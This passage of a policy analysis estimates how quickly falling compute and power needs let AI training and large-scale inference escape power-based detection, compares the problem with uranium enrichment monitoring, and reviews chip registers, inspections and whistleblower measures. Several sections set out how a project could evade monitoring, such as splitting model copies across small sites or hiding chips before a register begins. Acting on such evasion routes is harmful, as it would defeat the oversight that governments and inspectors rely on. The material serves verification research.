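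The small developer also starts with much less capacity to run its model. Once training ends, the chips that trained the large model could run about 60,000 copies of it, while the chips that trained the small model could run about 600 copies of the small one.

### Ord's argument and the replies

Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if developers can add capability after training, a limit on training compute no longer limits what a model can do. His example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Under standard assumptions, that would reduce the training run's power draw from 380 MW to 0.4 MW. Operators can also spread inference across many locations more easily than pre-training, so governments would learn less from watching the largest data centers.

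Ruiloba Portilla replies that the data weaken this example. The exchange rate alone gives a figure close to Ord's. At 1.4 orders of magnitude more tokens for each order of training compute saved, replacing three orders would take about 16,000 times more tokens. The plateaus are a better objection, because further tokens can't replace training once scores level off, and nobody has shown that a model can keep improving across so wide a range. Ord acknowledges the plateaus but expects developers to delay them. OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

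Ord doesn't propose abandoning compute thresholds, since large models benefit from inference too. He suggests regulators test models with large inference budgets, or add a lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models trained to reason at length. The lower threshold would cover more of the dangerous models, but a training run of that size draws only 0.4 MW, so inspectors couldn't rely on power draw to enforce it.

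Researchers also disagree about how long heavy inference will remain necessary. Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts for o1 that developers would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. If so, using new capabilities would continue to take a lot of power. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better methods have probably improved the returns to reinforcement learning since then.

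Epoch AI also notes that the cost of using a fixed capability falls by very roughly 5× to 10× a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the total cost. Prices don't directly measure electricity use, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small distilled models. If power use fell at the same rate as cost, 1,000 copies of the small model would need about 1 MW after a year instead of 6 MW.

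Ord's other concern is a loop in which a model reasons at length, a new model learns to produce the same answers directly, and the developer repeats the process. AlphaGo Zero improved this way. Much of the loop's compute goes into generating answers, which a developer could do at ordinary inference sites. Falling inference costs make the loop more affordable, but Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that developers have made it work for language models. The loop wouldn't get around a limit that counts all training compute, because generating the answers is part of training.

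### Uses that need a few answers and uses that need many copies

Power monitoring is least useful against someone who needs only a few answers. Ord's example is information that would help make chemical or biological weapons. A 1 MW site uses 720,000 kilowatt-hours in 30 days, more than a million times what one copy of the large model uses in an hour, so even a site that small could run an enormous amount of inference on one question. The model's performance would plateau long before the site ran short of power.

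AI-driven cyberattacks can draw little power or a lot, depending on the number of targets and how fast the attacker must act. Axios reports that OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. An attacker with one target might need a handful of copies, and one who could wait might run them slowly to draw less power. Attacking thousands of targets before their owners could react would take many copies running at once.

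Mass surveillance, large-scale fraud and replacing much of a workforce need sustained computing capacity. Running one million copies would take 630 MW with the large model and 6,300 MW with the small one. Automated AI research also needs many copies, plus chips for the experiments they design. A state that wanted these capabilities for strategic advantage would probably have to build sites that satellites could find, even if it had trained the model at 4 MW.

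Large-scale use gives observers a second chance to detect the model, but by then it already exists and its owner may have copied it elsewhere. Observers would also have to recognise the use as suspicious. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts in the two years to the end of 2025, so 1,000 copies of the small model would use only 0.3% as much electricity as that one company. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6×. The owner can therefore hide more copies in each megawatt of legitimate capacity than before.

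The owner can also divide the copies between sites, since the copies don't need to exchange data the way chips in a pre-training run do. Sixty 100 kW sites could together run nearly 1,000 copies of the small model, and each site would be far too small for satellites to recognise.

Reinforcement learning has the same flexibility, because separate groups of chips can generate attempts at problems and send the results to a central site that updates the model. Most of the chips then do the same work as chips running a public chatbot, and load patterns were already a poor way to tell training from use. A developer could openly rent that capacity as an inference service and run only the updates at its own site. It would still need closely connected chips for pre-training, unless it started from published weights.

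## When a given capability drops below the detection thresholds

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and better chips reduce the power needed for each operation. Because these gains multiply, a tenfold fall in the compute needed over a year, combined with chips that do 1.6 times as much work per watt, would cut the power needed by a factor of 16. The two rates give an estimate of how long it takes for a capability first reached at a large, visible site to become achievable at a site that outsiders would miss.

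### The crossing-time formula

Suppose a developer first reaches a capability with a training run that draws a known amount of power. If both rates stay constant, then after t years:

power needed = starting power / (algorithmic progress × gain in compute per watt)^t

The crossing time is the value of t at which the power needed equals the detection threshold:

crossing time = ln(starting power / detection threshold) / (ln(algorithmic progress) + ln(gain in compute per watt))

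Both rates are yearly factors, and ln is the natural logarithm. Power falls by the same factor each year, so the fall from 100 MW to 10 MW takes as long as the fall from 10 MW to 1 MW.

The formula assumes that the follower's run matches the leader's in length and utilisation, and that the follower has the most efficient methods and newest chips of the day. A less skilled team, or one that can't buy new chips, would take longer. The formula counts time from the leader's release to the follower's because researchers measure catch-up progress between release dates. The follower's training run would therefore begin some months before the crossing time.

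### How fast chips improve

Scher and Thiergart put the gain in compute per watt at about 1.6× a year and warned that it would weaken power-based detection. They cited Epoch AI's data, but Epoch AI's own summaries give a lower rate. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.4×, and *AI energy use*, a page with entries up to September 2026, gives about the same.

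The rate at which chips become more energy-efficient depends on which chips analysts count. EPRI cites 1.26× a year for 47 chips released between 2010 and 2023, and 1.4× for nine widely used AI chips. Nvidia's step from the H100 to the B200 works out to 1.27× a year. Google's step from the TPU v5e to the v6 gave 1.67× in just over a year. EPRI's forecast uses 1.33× to 1.52× a year. The higher figure allows for a switch to training with 8-bit numbers, which need less work per operation than 16-bit ones.

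The chipmaker AMD expects faster gains. It aims to improve the energy efficiency of whole racks 20-fold between 2024 and 2030, or 1.65× a year, and estimates a fourfold gain by 2026, or 2× a year. AMD chose the training workload used to measure the 20-fold goal and has an interest in reporting a high figure.

As another check, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. Those are yearly factors of 3.3 and 2.3, so compute per watt at the largest sites has risen about 1.4× a year.

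Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, holds about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026. Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 4.5 times the compute on 1.7 times the power. Each building has the same estimated IT power, 79 MW.

| Building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
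|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 5,100 |

Across the whole site, compute per megawatt would rise 2.7-fold in just over two years, or 1.6× a year. Epoch AI used assumptions about chip efficiency to make this projection, so it isn't independent evidence for that rate, and Google had not started on buildings 4 and 5 by May 2026. The first three buildings give better evidence. Between the first and the third, compute per megawatt rose 2.8-fold in 2.2 years, also about 1.6× a year, although Epoch AI inferred which chips they hold.

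The 79 MW is less than half the figure in Epoch AI's worked example for a Google building in the same city. An error that affected every building equally would not change the trend. Epoch AI also counts 8-bit operations here, so the figures apply to training only where developers can train at that precision.

A rate of 1.6× a year is therefore plausible but towards the high end of the evidence. The exact figure has little effect on the crossing time.

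### From 100 MW to the thresholds

A 100 MW run on H100s performs about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and EPRI puts the largest runs in early 2025 at about 100 MW. Satellites can probably find sites above about 10 MW, but 1 MW sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings, and 0.1 MW sites are even harder.

With algorithmic progress of 10× a year, a capability that initially takes 100 MW to train drops below a 1 MW threshold in about 1.7 years. The natural logarithm of that 100-fold reduction is 4.61. Algorithmic progress contributes 2.30 a year and chip efficiency 0.47, so the crossing time is 4.61 / 2.77. In that time, the compute needed falls about 46-fold, and more efficient chips supply the remaining factor of 2.2.

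| Algorithmic progress per year | Where the rate comes from | Years to 10 MW | Years to 1 MW | Years to 0.1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2× (2.23× before rounding) | Experiments on gains that grow with scale | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 3× | Average progress in pre-training | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 10× | Ho's judgement for all training compute | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 16× | Scher's median for catch-up progress | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
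| 60× | Scher's weighted mean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The evidence on catch-up progress favours the rows for 10× and 16×. At those rates, a capability that first took 100 MW to train falls below the satellite threshold after eight to ten months and below 1 MW in less than two years. Even at the slowest rate, it falls below 1 MW in less than four years.

Some capabilities have a crossing time of zero because they never need a training run large enough to detect. In the 2025 version of a paper on how AI capabilities spread, Pilz and colleagues point out that the protein model AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, which one H100 could do in three days. They suggest that similar tools could play a part in developing biological weapons.

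### Which input matters most

In the next table's base case, a capability that takes 100 MW to train drops below a 1 MW threshold after 1.7 years, assuming 10× algorithmic progress and 1.6× chip progress a year. The table then changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 2× to 50× a year | 4.0 to 1.1 years |
| Detection threshold | 10 to 0.1 MW | 0.8 to 2.5 years |
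| Starting power | 33 to 300 MW | 1.3 to 2.1 years |
| Gain in compute per watt | 1.26× to 2× a year | 1.8 to 1.5 years |

The range for algorithmic progress is the 80% interval that Anson Ho gave in Epoch AI's essay on software progress. Varying algorithmic progress across that range changes the crossing time by almost three years, more than any other input does. The whole range of published chip rates changes it by only about three months. Chip rates matter more if algorithmic progress is slow. When algorithmic progress is 3× a year, the same range moves the crossing time from 3.5 years to 2.6.

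The table also shows how much time better detection would gain. If analysts could lower their threshold tenfold, for example from 10 MW to 1 MW, they could detect training runs for a given capability for about 18 months longer if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, ten months longer at 10× and six months longer at 60×. They would gain that time only once for each capability.

Starting power is uncertain for two reasons. Outside estimates of a run's compute are often wrong by a factor of 3, which shifts the crossing time by about five months if efficiency improves 10× a year. The leader may also be inefficient. If it uses 100 MW for something the best methods could already achieve with 25 MW, the true crossing time is six months shorter than the formula gives.

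### Capabilities that have already crossed

GPT-4's history fits the formula quite well. In 28 months, the power needed to match its score on the Intelligence Index fell from 22 MW on A100s to about 50 kW on H100s, a drop of about 400-fold, or roughly 13× a year. At a steady rate, the power needed would have fallen below 10 MW after four months, 1 MW after 14 months and 0.1 MW after 25 months.

Multiplying Scher's rate for that score, 8.6× a year, by 1.6× for chips gives a predicted fall of about 14× a year, very close to the actual fall. The match tests only the chip rate, because the 8.6× figure comes from the same models.

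GPT-5's level came within reach of smaller sites faster. Kimi K2.5 came close to it about half a year later, using 2.2 MW instead of 25 MW, both on standard terms. With efficiency gains of 10× a year, and ignoring better chips, that drop in power should have taken about a year. Because of distillation and the speculative compute estimate for GPT-5, the case doesn't establish a faster general rate, but it shows that a capability can drop below the 10 MW threshold within months.

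### Why the largest runs become easier to see

The largest runs have kept growing despite the same efficiency gains. Epoch AI estimates that their training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020. If chips' computation per watt grows 1.6× a year and runs stay the same length, the power drawn by the largest run grows by 5 / 1.6, or about 3.1× a year.

The next table follows a capability first reached at 100 MW, together with the largest run of each later year if that growth continues.

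| Years after the first run | Same capability, 3× algorithmic progress | Same capability, 10× algorithmic progress | Largest run of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 1 | 21 MW | 6 MW | 310 MW |
| 2 | 4 MW | 0.4 MW | 980 MW |
| 3 | 0.9 MW | 0.02 MW | 3,100 MW |

After two years, the largest training run draws nearly 100 times the power of a typical small site that satellites can just recognise, while a run that reproduces the old capability draws much less power than such a site. An observer could therefore get better at finding frontier training every year and still lose the ability to find sites that reproduce a given capability.

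EPRI uses a similar calculation, but also allows for longer runs:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in run length × gain in compute per watt)

With compute growing 4× a year, runs lengthening by 26% and chips becoming 40% more energy-efficient, power grows about 2.3× a year. That is close to the 2.2× a year that EPRI observed between 2018 and 2025. EPRI expects runs to lengthen more slowly, which would put power growth between 2.2× and 2.9× a year. The largest run would then draw 4,000 to 16,000 MW by 2030. Nearly all the growth comes from the number of chips, since Epoch AI finds that each chip's power draw rises only a few percent a year. More chips need more buildings and cooling equipment, which also makes a site easier to recognise.

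Recent runs with known hardware have grown more slowly than threefold. Grok 4's run drew an estimated 190 MW, and a little over a year later GPT-6 Astra's chips drew about 250 MW. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing the details. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now holds 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and a run that used all of them would be far larger than either of these two.

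The compute used in the largest runs also can't keep growing 5× a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by only 2.5× a year, so the largest run would take up an ever larger share of the supply. Ostrovsky notes that the largest American power plant can generate about 7,000 MW, while a frontier run could require 10,000 MW by the end of the decade. EPRI expects a slowdown by the 2030s at the latest. But if runs stayed the same length, the power needed for the largest ones would start to fall only when their compute grew by less than 1.6× a year. If compute grew 2.5× a year, the power needed would still rise by more than half each year.

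As frontier runs grow, new capabilities also stay detectable for longer. If the largest run grows from 100 MW to 1,000 MW in two years, a capability first reached at the end of that time starts at 100 times the 10 MW threshold instead of ten times. At 10× algorithmic progress, it would take 20 months to fall to the threshold instead of ten. This applies only if the capability requires a run that large.

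### Wider access and better leading models

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why both trends follow from the same cause. In their model, a developer invests i dollars in training compute. Hardware converts the money into operations, and algorithms convert the operations into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h gives the number of operations an investment buys, and f_a gives the performance those operations achieve. Better chips raise f_h, and better algorithms raise f_a. Either improvement reduces the investment needed to reach a given performance (the access effect) and increases the performance a given investment achieves (the performance effect).

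If large investors, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academic teams each keep their spending constant, the large investors reach a new capability first. Efficiency gains then bring it within reach of the companies and later the individuals and academic teams, but by that time the large investors have more advanced capabilities. In reality, the large investors also increase their spending faster than the others and keep some of their methods secret, which widens the gap.

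Pilz and colleagues measure efficiency in dollars, citing an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Their model works much the same way for watts. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, close to the growth in performance per watt. Epoch AI also estimates that large data centers typically cost about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At that price, a 100 MW site costs about $3 billion, a 10 MW site $300 million and a 1 MW site $30 million. Once a capability needs less than 1 MW, many more organisations can afford a site that could produce it, so inspectors have to consider more organisations and have more difficulty finding each one.

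The performance effect could weaken. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further spending on it achieves almost nothing. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) argues that something similar will happen more widely. Each extra dollar of training compute improves a model less than the one before, so "meek" models trained with modest resources will eventually approach the best ones. If that is right, watching the largest sites will reveal less and less about who has the most capable models. Frontier runs are still growing, which suggests that developers still expect the extra compute to be worthwhile.

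The performance effect is more reassuring for some dangers than for others. Scher and Thiergart note that if a policy concerns the highest capabilities at a given time, monitoring those with the most compute may be enough. That could apply to military competition, where an advantage over rivals matters most. It doesn't apply to a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, because that model is just as dangerous after the leaders have built a better one.

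Better leading models can sometimes reduce that second kind of danger. Pilz and colleagues suggest leaders could use them defensively, for example to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt this will work as well in biology, where attack may be much easier than defence. Governments would have roughly the crossing time to prepare such defences. After that, outsiders could no longer see who else was training a comparable model.

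### Experiments and failed runs

The formula counts only the final training run, not experiments or failed attempts. Ostrovsky reports that the final run accounted for less than 25% of research and development compute at each of three companies Epoch AI studied: OpenAI, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai). A project with a similar split needs at least four times as much compute as the formula assumes.

Experiments extend the visible period mainly for projects that do the work quickly. If a project did all the work in 100 days, it would need four times the power of a single 100-day run, and the crossing time would be six months longer at 10× algorithmic progress or 11 months longer at 3×. If it spread the same work evenly over a year, it would need only about 1.1 times the power of that single run.

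A follower can also skip many of the leader's experiments, because it knows which approach worked. It still has to make that approach work on its own chips and data. MiniMax and Zhipu are followers themselves, and a state project with less experience than either might need more attempts.

### Longer runs

The formula also assumes a constant run length, although a longer run needs less power and could bring a capability below the threshold sooner. EPRI puts the training run at about 90 days for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and perhaps 120 for Grok 3. The longest disclosed run among recent large models was 180 days, for the open model Falcon-180B. In EPRI's scenarios, run length grows 10 to 20% a year, and at 15% runs would reach 200 days by 2030.

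Progress itself limits how long a run is worth making. A project that can use only a fixed amount of power can start early with a long run, or wait for better methods and chips and then need a shorter one. If it fixes its methods and chips at the start, waiting pays as long as each day of delay shortens the run by more than a day. That is true until the run length falls to:

longest worthwhile run = 1 / (ln(algorithmic progress) + ln(gain in compute per watt))

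If chips improve 1.6× a year, the best run length is about 230 days at 3× annual algorithmic progress, 130 days at 10× and 80 days at 60×. A project using the best run length would finish about two months sooner than a 100-day run on the same power at 3×, but less than a week sooner at 10×. At the rates that fit the evidence best, longer runs therefore make very little difference to when a capability drops below the detection thresholds.

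EPRI cites a limit of 14 to 15 months, which Sevilla and colleagues calculated in 2022. That limit corresponds under the rule above to combined progress of 2.3× a year, slower than the rate in any row of the main table. A project could also update its methods partway through a run, which would make a longer run more worthwhile than the rule implies.

The formula treats each run as the work of one site, and spreading training over many sites weakens detection of any single site.

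### Slower progress under an agreement

An international agreement could change both rates. Restricting AI research would slow algorithmic progress, and restricting chip sales would force a secret project to use the chips it already had. The next table assumes a starting power of 100 MW and a detection threshold of 1 MW. The figure of 2× a year under research restrictions is only an illustration.

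| Conditions | Algorithmic progress | Gain in compute per watt | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 10× | 1.6× | 1.7 years |
| No new chips for the project | 10× | None | 2.0 years |
| Research restrictions | 2× | 1.6× | 4.0 years |
| Both | 2× | None | 6.6 years |

Stopping the supply of new chips delays the point at which power use falls below the threshold by only four months. It could do much more by leaving a project with too few chips for the training run, but the formula doesn't include that effect. Slowing research adds more than two years of delay, and the two restrictions together add nearly five.

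Nobody has established how much a research ban would slow progress. Koopmanschap and Barten leave that question to future work, although they regard the falling compute requirement as the main threat to detection. Many developers haven't yet made full use of public methods and datasets, which a ban couldn't remove, so the compute needed for a given capability would probably keep falling for some time after research stopped. States would also find it hard to tell whether a rival's researchers had stopped, since work on better methods requires much less compute than frontier training.

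Slower progress would also make long runs more attractive. With algorithmic progress at 2× a year and no new chips, the longest worthwhile run rises to about 530 days. Such a run needs less than a fifth of the power of a 100-day run, and a project limited to 1 MW could finish more than a year sooner by choosing the longer run. If an agreement slowed research, monitors would therefore need to watch for small loads that last for years, and meter readings could help them do so.

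### Faster progress from automated research

AI systems that do AI research could instead raise these rates. Scher and Thiergart point out that algorithmic progress comes largely from intellectual work, which developers may automate relatively early. Bengio and colleagues think overall AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030, and they name automated research as one possible cause of acceleration.

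If algorithmic progress rose to 100× a year, a capability first reached at 100 MW would fall to 10 MW in about five months, to 1 MW in 11 months and to 0.1 MW in 16 months. A 100-day training run would take up most of the time before the capability fell below the satellite threshold, and a government that needed a year to negotiate an inspection would arrive too late.

The case for such an acceleration depends on how much extra progress each increase in research effort brings. Epoch AI describes models in which better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI. Each round of improvement makes the next one faster if the returns to research effort are above a critical value; otherwise the process fades out. Published estimates fall on both sides of that value. Some assume that algorithmic progress has been only 3× a year, and correcting that assumption makes acceleration more likely.

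The need for compute could slow this process. If the most valuable new methods work only in large runs, automated researchers would need ever larger runs to test and benefit from them. Those runs would be visible, and the gains would reach small sites more slowly. The evidence for this is thin, and automated researchers might find ways around the need for large runs.

Faster research at the frontier shortens the crossing time only if the results spread. A developer that automated its research could keep the new methods secret, in which case the most efficient methods in use would improve much faster than those available to a follower. The follower would then have to steal the methods, learn from the leader's models or automate its own research. The last option would take many chips to run the AI researchers and their experiments, and a site large enough for both might be easier to detect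 than the training run that followed.

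## What can find the sites that power and heat do not reveal

Nuclear inspectors have already lost power and heat as signals of uranium enrichment. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, to a few percent for reactor fuel and about 90% for a bomb. The first big enrichment plants used as much electricity as cities, and satellites could detect their heat. Later plants used so little electricity that governments had to find them mostly through informants, purchase records and photographs of construction.

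### How centrifuges hid uranium enrichment

Early enrichment plants pumped uranium gas through more than a thousand porous barriers in turn, a method called gaseous diffusion. By 1945, the American plant at Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to R. Scott Kemp in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). A gas centrifuge instead spins the gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects at the wall. Wood, Glaser and Kemp explain in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008) that even first-generation machines can produce weapons-grade uranium in 30 to 40 stages.

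Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). According to ENEA, Italy's energy research agency, diffusion takes 2,400 to 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU and centrifuges take 50 to 60, or about 45 times less. The table applies the midpoints of those ranges to plant capacities from *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs* (Laughter, 2007). The last row shows the enrichment needed to produce 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, roughly enough for one bomb.

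| Output per year | Power with diffusion | Power with centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8 million SWU (Georges Besse diffusion plant, France) | 3,000 MW | 68 MW |
| 20,000 SWU (upper estimate for the Kahuta centrifuge plant, Pakistan) | 5.6 MW | 0.13 MW |
| 4,500 SWU (one bomb) | 1.3 MW | 0.03 MW |

In *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, Bernstein (2001) estimates an energy saving of only about tenfold. Even with that smaller saving, Kahuta would draw only about half a megawatt.

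Remote detection worked well for gaseous diffusion plants. In *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, Zhang and von Hippel (2000) concluded that images with 1 m resolution would show vapour plumes from the large cooling towers of working plants. Bernstein found the three main buildings of a diffusion plant in Ohio in Landsat thermal images with 120 m pixels. He calculated that the machinery inside typically made the roofs at least 10 to 15 °C warmer than the air.

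Wood and colleagues estimate that centrifuge plants give off about 160 watts per square metre, compared with 10,000 for diffusion plants. The centrifuge figure is about the same as that of an average food service building, so infrared cameras can't single these plants out. The plants also leak so little gas that detectors would have to be within a few kilometres. An inspector could use such a detector to check a suspected site, but not to search a country.

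### How governments found Iran's plants

Iran's centrifuge programme had been secret for more than 15 years when an Iranian dissident group publicly revealed its plant at Natanz in August 2002. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), Jeffrey Lewis argues that American intelligence already knew about the plant. Press reports he cites describe analysts combining reconnaissance images with information about Iran's purchases. The images helped because Iran had dug two enormous holes for the underground halls, not because the plant gave off heat. The United States had also reportedly recruited a member of the smuggling network that sold Iran its centrifuge designs.

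The United States, Britain and France found a second Iranian enrichment plant near Qom. The White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) records that officials had expected Iran to build another secret site, because inspectors would notice any attempt to make bomb material at Natanz. Intelligence agencies spent several years looking for one. The plant they found had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, enough for a bomb or two a year. Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* reports that the agencies then watched the construction for several years, but did not have high confidence that the site was for enrichment until 2009.

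Intelligence also missed a lot. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, reports that Western agencies apparently didn't know how the Qom project had begun until they gained access to a seized Iranian archive in 2018. The institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* quotes a November 2025 statement in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said it did not know the precise location of another Iranian enrichment plant. These examples include only plants that somebody eventually discovered or Iran disclosed.

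*Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) concludes that environmental sensors are so easy to counter that long-term verification will have to rely on something else.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Centrifuges brought a one-time cut of about 45-fold in the electricity needed for each unit of enrichment, but a bomb still takes about as much enrichment as it did in 1945. In AI, the compute needed for a given capability is falling too. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, the power needed for that capability falls by the same factor of 45 in 20 months, even without better chips. An AI developer can also run a better algorithm on the chips it already has, whereas a centrifuge programme had to build new machines.

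AI chips are easier to control than the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or restricted materials. Hardly any state could make a modern AI chip, so a government that wants to hide a data center usually has to buy its chips from a few known companies, and each purchase can leave a record.

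A trained AI model is harder to control than enriched uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium and detect traces of it, as the IAEA did with highly enriched uranium on Iranian equipment, but a model is a file that its owner can copy and move within hours. AI training also leaves less time to act. Observers watched the Qom site for years before it could operate, but a project that moved existing chips into an old factory could finish a training run in 100 days.

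### The three tasks of an agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They argue that only the third task breaks down as the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks.

To keep monitored chips within the rules, inspectors would gather them in known buildings and install cameras and devices that measure power and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the declared work to check that it matched. If doubts remained, they could cut the power to the whole building. As training requires less compute, more sites need monitoring, which makes this more expensive, but Koopmanschap and Barten think it remains feasible because inspectors monitor each chip individually.

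That is too optimistic unless inspectors are willing to shut sites down. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that external sensors leave a margin of error, which matters more as AI needs less compute. If the sensors at a site with 100,000 H100s can account for 98% of the computing, the remaining 2% is equivalent to 2,000 chips. Those could perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, more than the estimated training compute of Kimi K2.5. The checks would also have to be continuous, because 10,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in three days. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, since a centrifuge plant can switch from reactor fuel to bomb material within days.

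Tracking new chips looks more secure because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building, or governments could halt production. If older and simpler chips became good enough for dangerous training, a state might try to build a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied.

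If tracking works, no new chips reach hidden sites, so the search for hidden chips is limited to those that existed when the agreement began. That makes the search much more manageable, but the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6× in a year. At that rate, each year's delay in reaching an agreement would leave 2.6 times as much capacity to account for.

Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips rather than looking for data centers. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 MW. It could run on military power, for example, since each of the US Navy's reactors can generate tens of megawatts or more. Searching for data centers would also waste effort, because when they wrote in 2024, more than 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI.

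### Records of chip production and sales

Epoch AI has used public information to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in 2026, Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (78%) to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The other 3.4 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

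Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, because a million H100s could perform 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, about seven times the estimate for Grok 4. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, because the owner may have moved it or rented it out.

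An agreement would give inspectors access to factory and sales records that Epoch AI doesn't have. South Africa shows how much an audit of production records can achieve. After the country dismantled its six nuclear weapons, the IAEA used the original records to recalculate an enrichment plant's output for each day. According to the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, the result matched South Africa's declaration to within 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or about 5%.

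That was an unusually cooperative country with a small weapons programme, yet the margin was about one bomb's worth. For 20.2 million chips, a 5% margin would be about a million chips. Chips are easier to audit than uranium because inspectors can count them and each can carry a serial number, but they have passed through many more hands.

Once chips are in a register, spot checks could be very effective. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors ask to see a random sample of chips, from manufacture until their owners destroy them. If 10,000 of 20.2 million registered chips had gone missing, a random sample of about 6,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. A modest team of inspectors could check that many, provided owners can't substitute other chips or blame every missing one on a breakdown. But a sample can't include chips that nobody registered, so a state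 planning to cheat would try to hide chips before the register began.

### Inspections

Inspectors can quickly establish whether a building contains AI chips, but they first need a reason to inspect it. Baker and colleagues therefore treat inspections of suspect sites as a supplement to other methods. Satellite images or tips could identify buildings to inspect, but they would be less likely to reveal a site underground or inside another kind of facility.

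States may also refuse access to some of the most suspicious places. Scher and Thiergart note that a rule covering every data center above 5 MW would include those that run classified government networks. A cheating state could put its AI chips in one of these and refuse inspection on national security grounds.

Other sensors are more useful for checking a site than for finding one. Instruments on the ground can pick up the vibration and noise of cooling equipment, even from an underground hall. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that somebody has to place them near the site, and that the operator can dampen the vibration. Intercepting data is also unlikely to reveal a training run, because the huge amounts of data the chips exchange stay inside the building and the operator can disconnect the site from the internet.

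### Whistleblowers and intelligence

The National Academies call human intelligence the surest way to find a hidden store of nuclear weapons. Secretive governments have often failed to prevent leaks. The Soviet Union learned many technical details of the American bomb project from people who worked on it, and senior officials defected from Iraq and North Korea. Human sources could also expose a data center that gives off no unusual signal, because people still have to buy the chips, install them and keep them running.

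Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include whistleblower protection. One of them, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, combines it with interviews, satellites and power data. Baker and colleagues suggest giving staff regular private meetings with inspectors, anonymous ways to report violations, and financial rewards. These measures need no new technology, so governments could introduce them at short notice.

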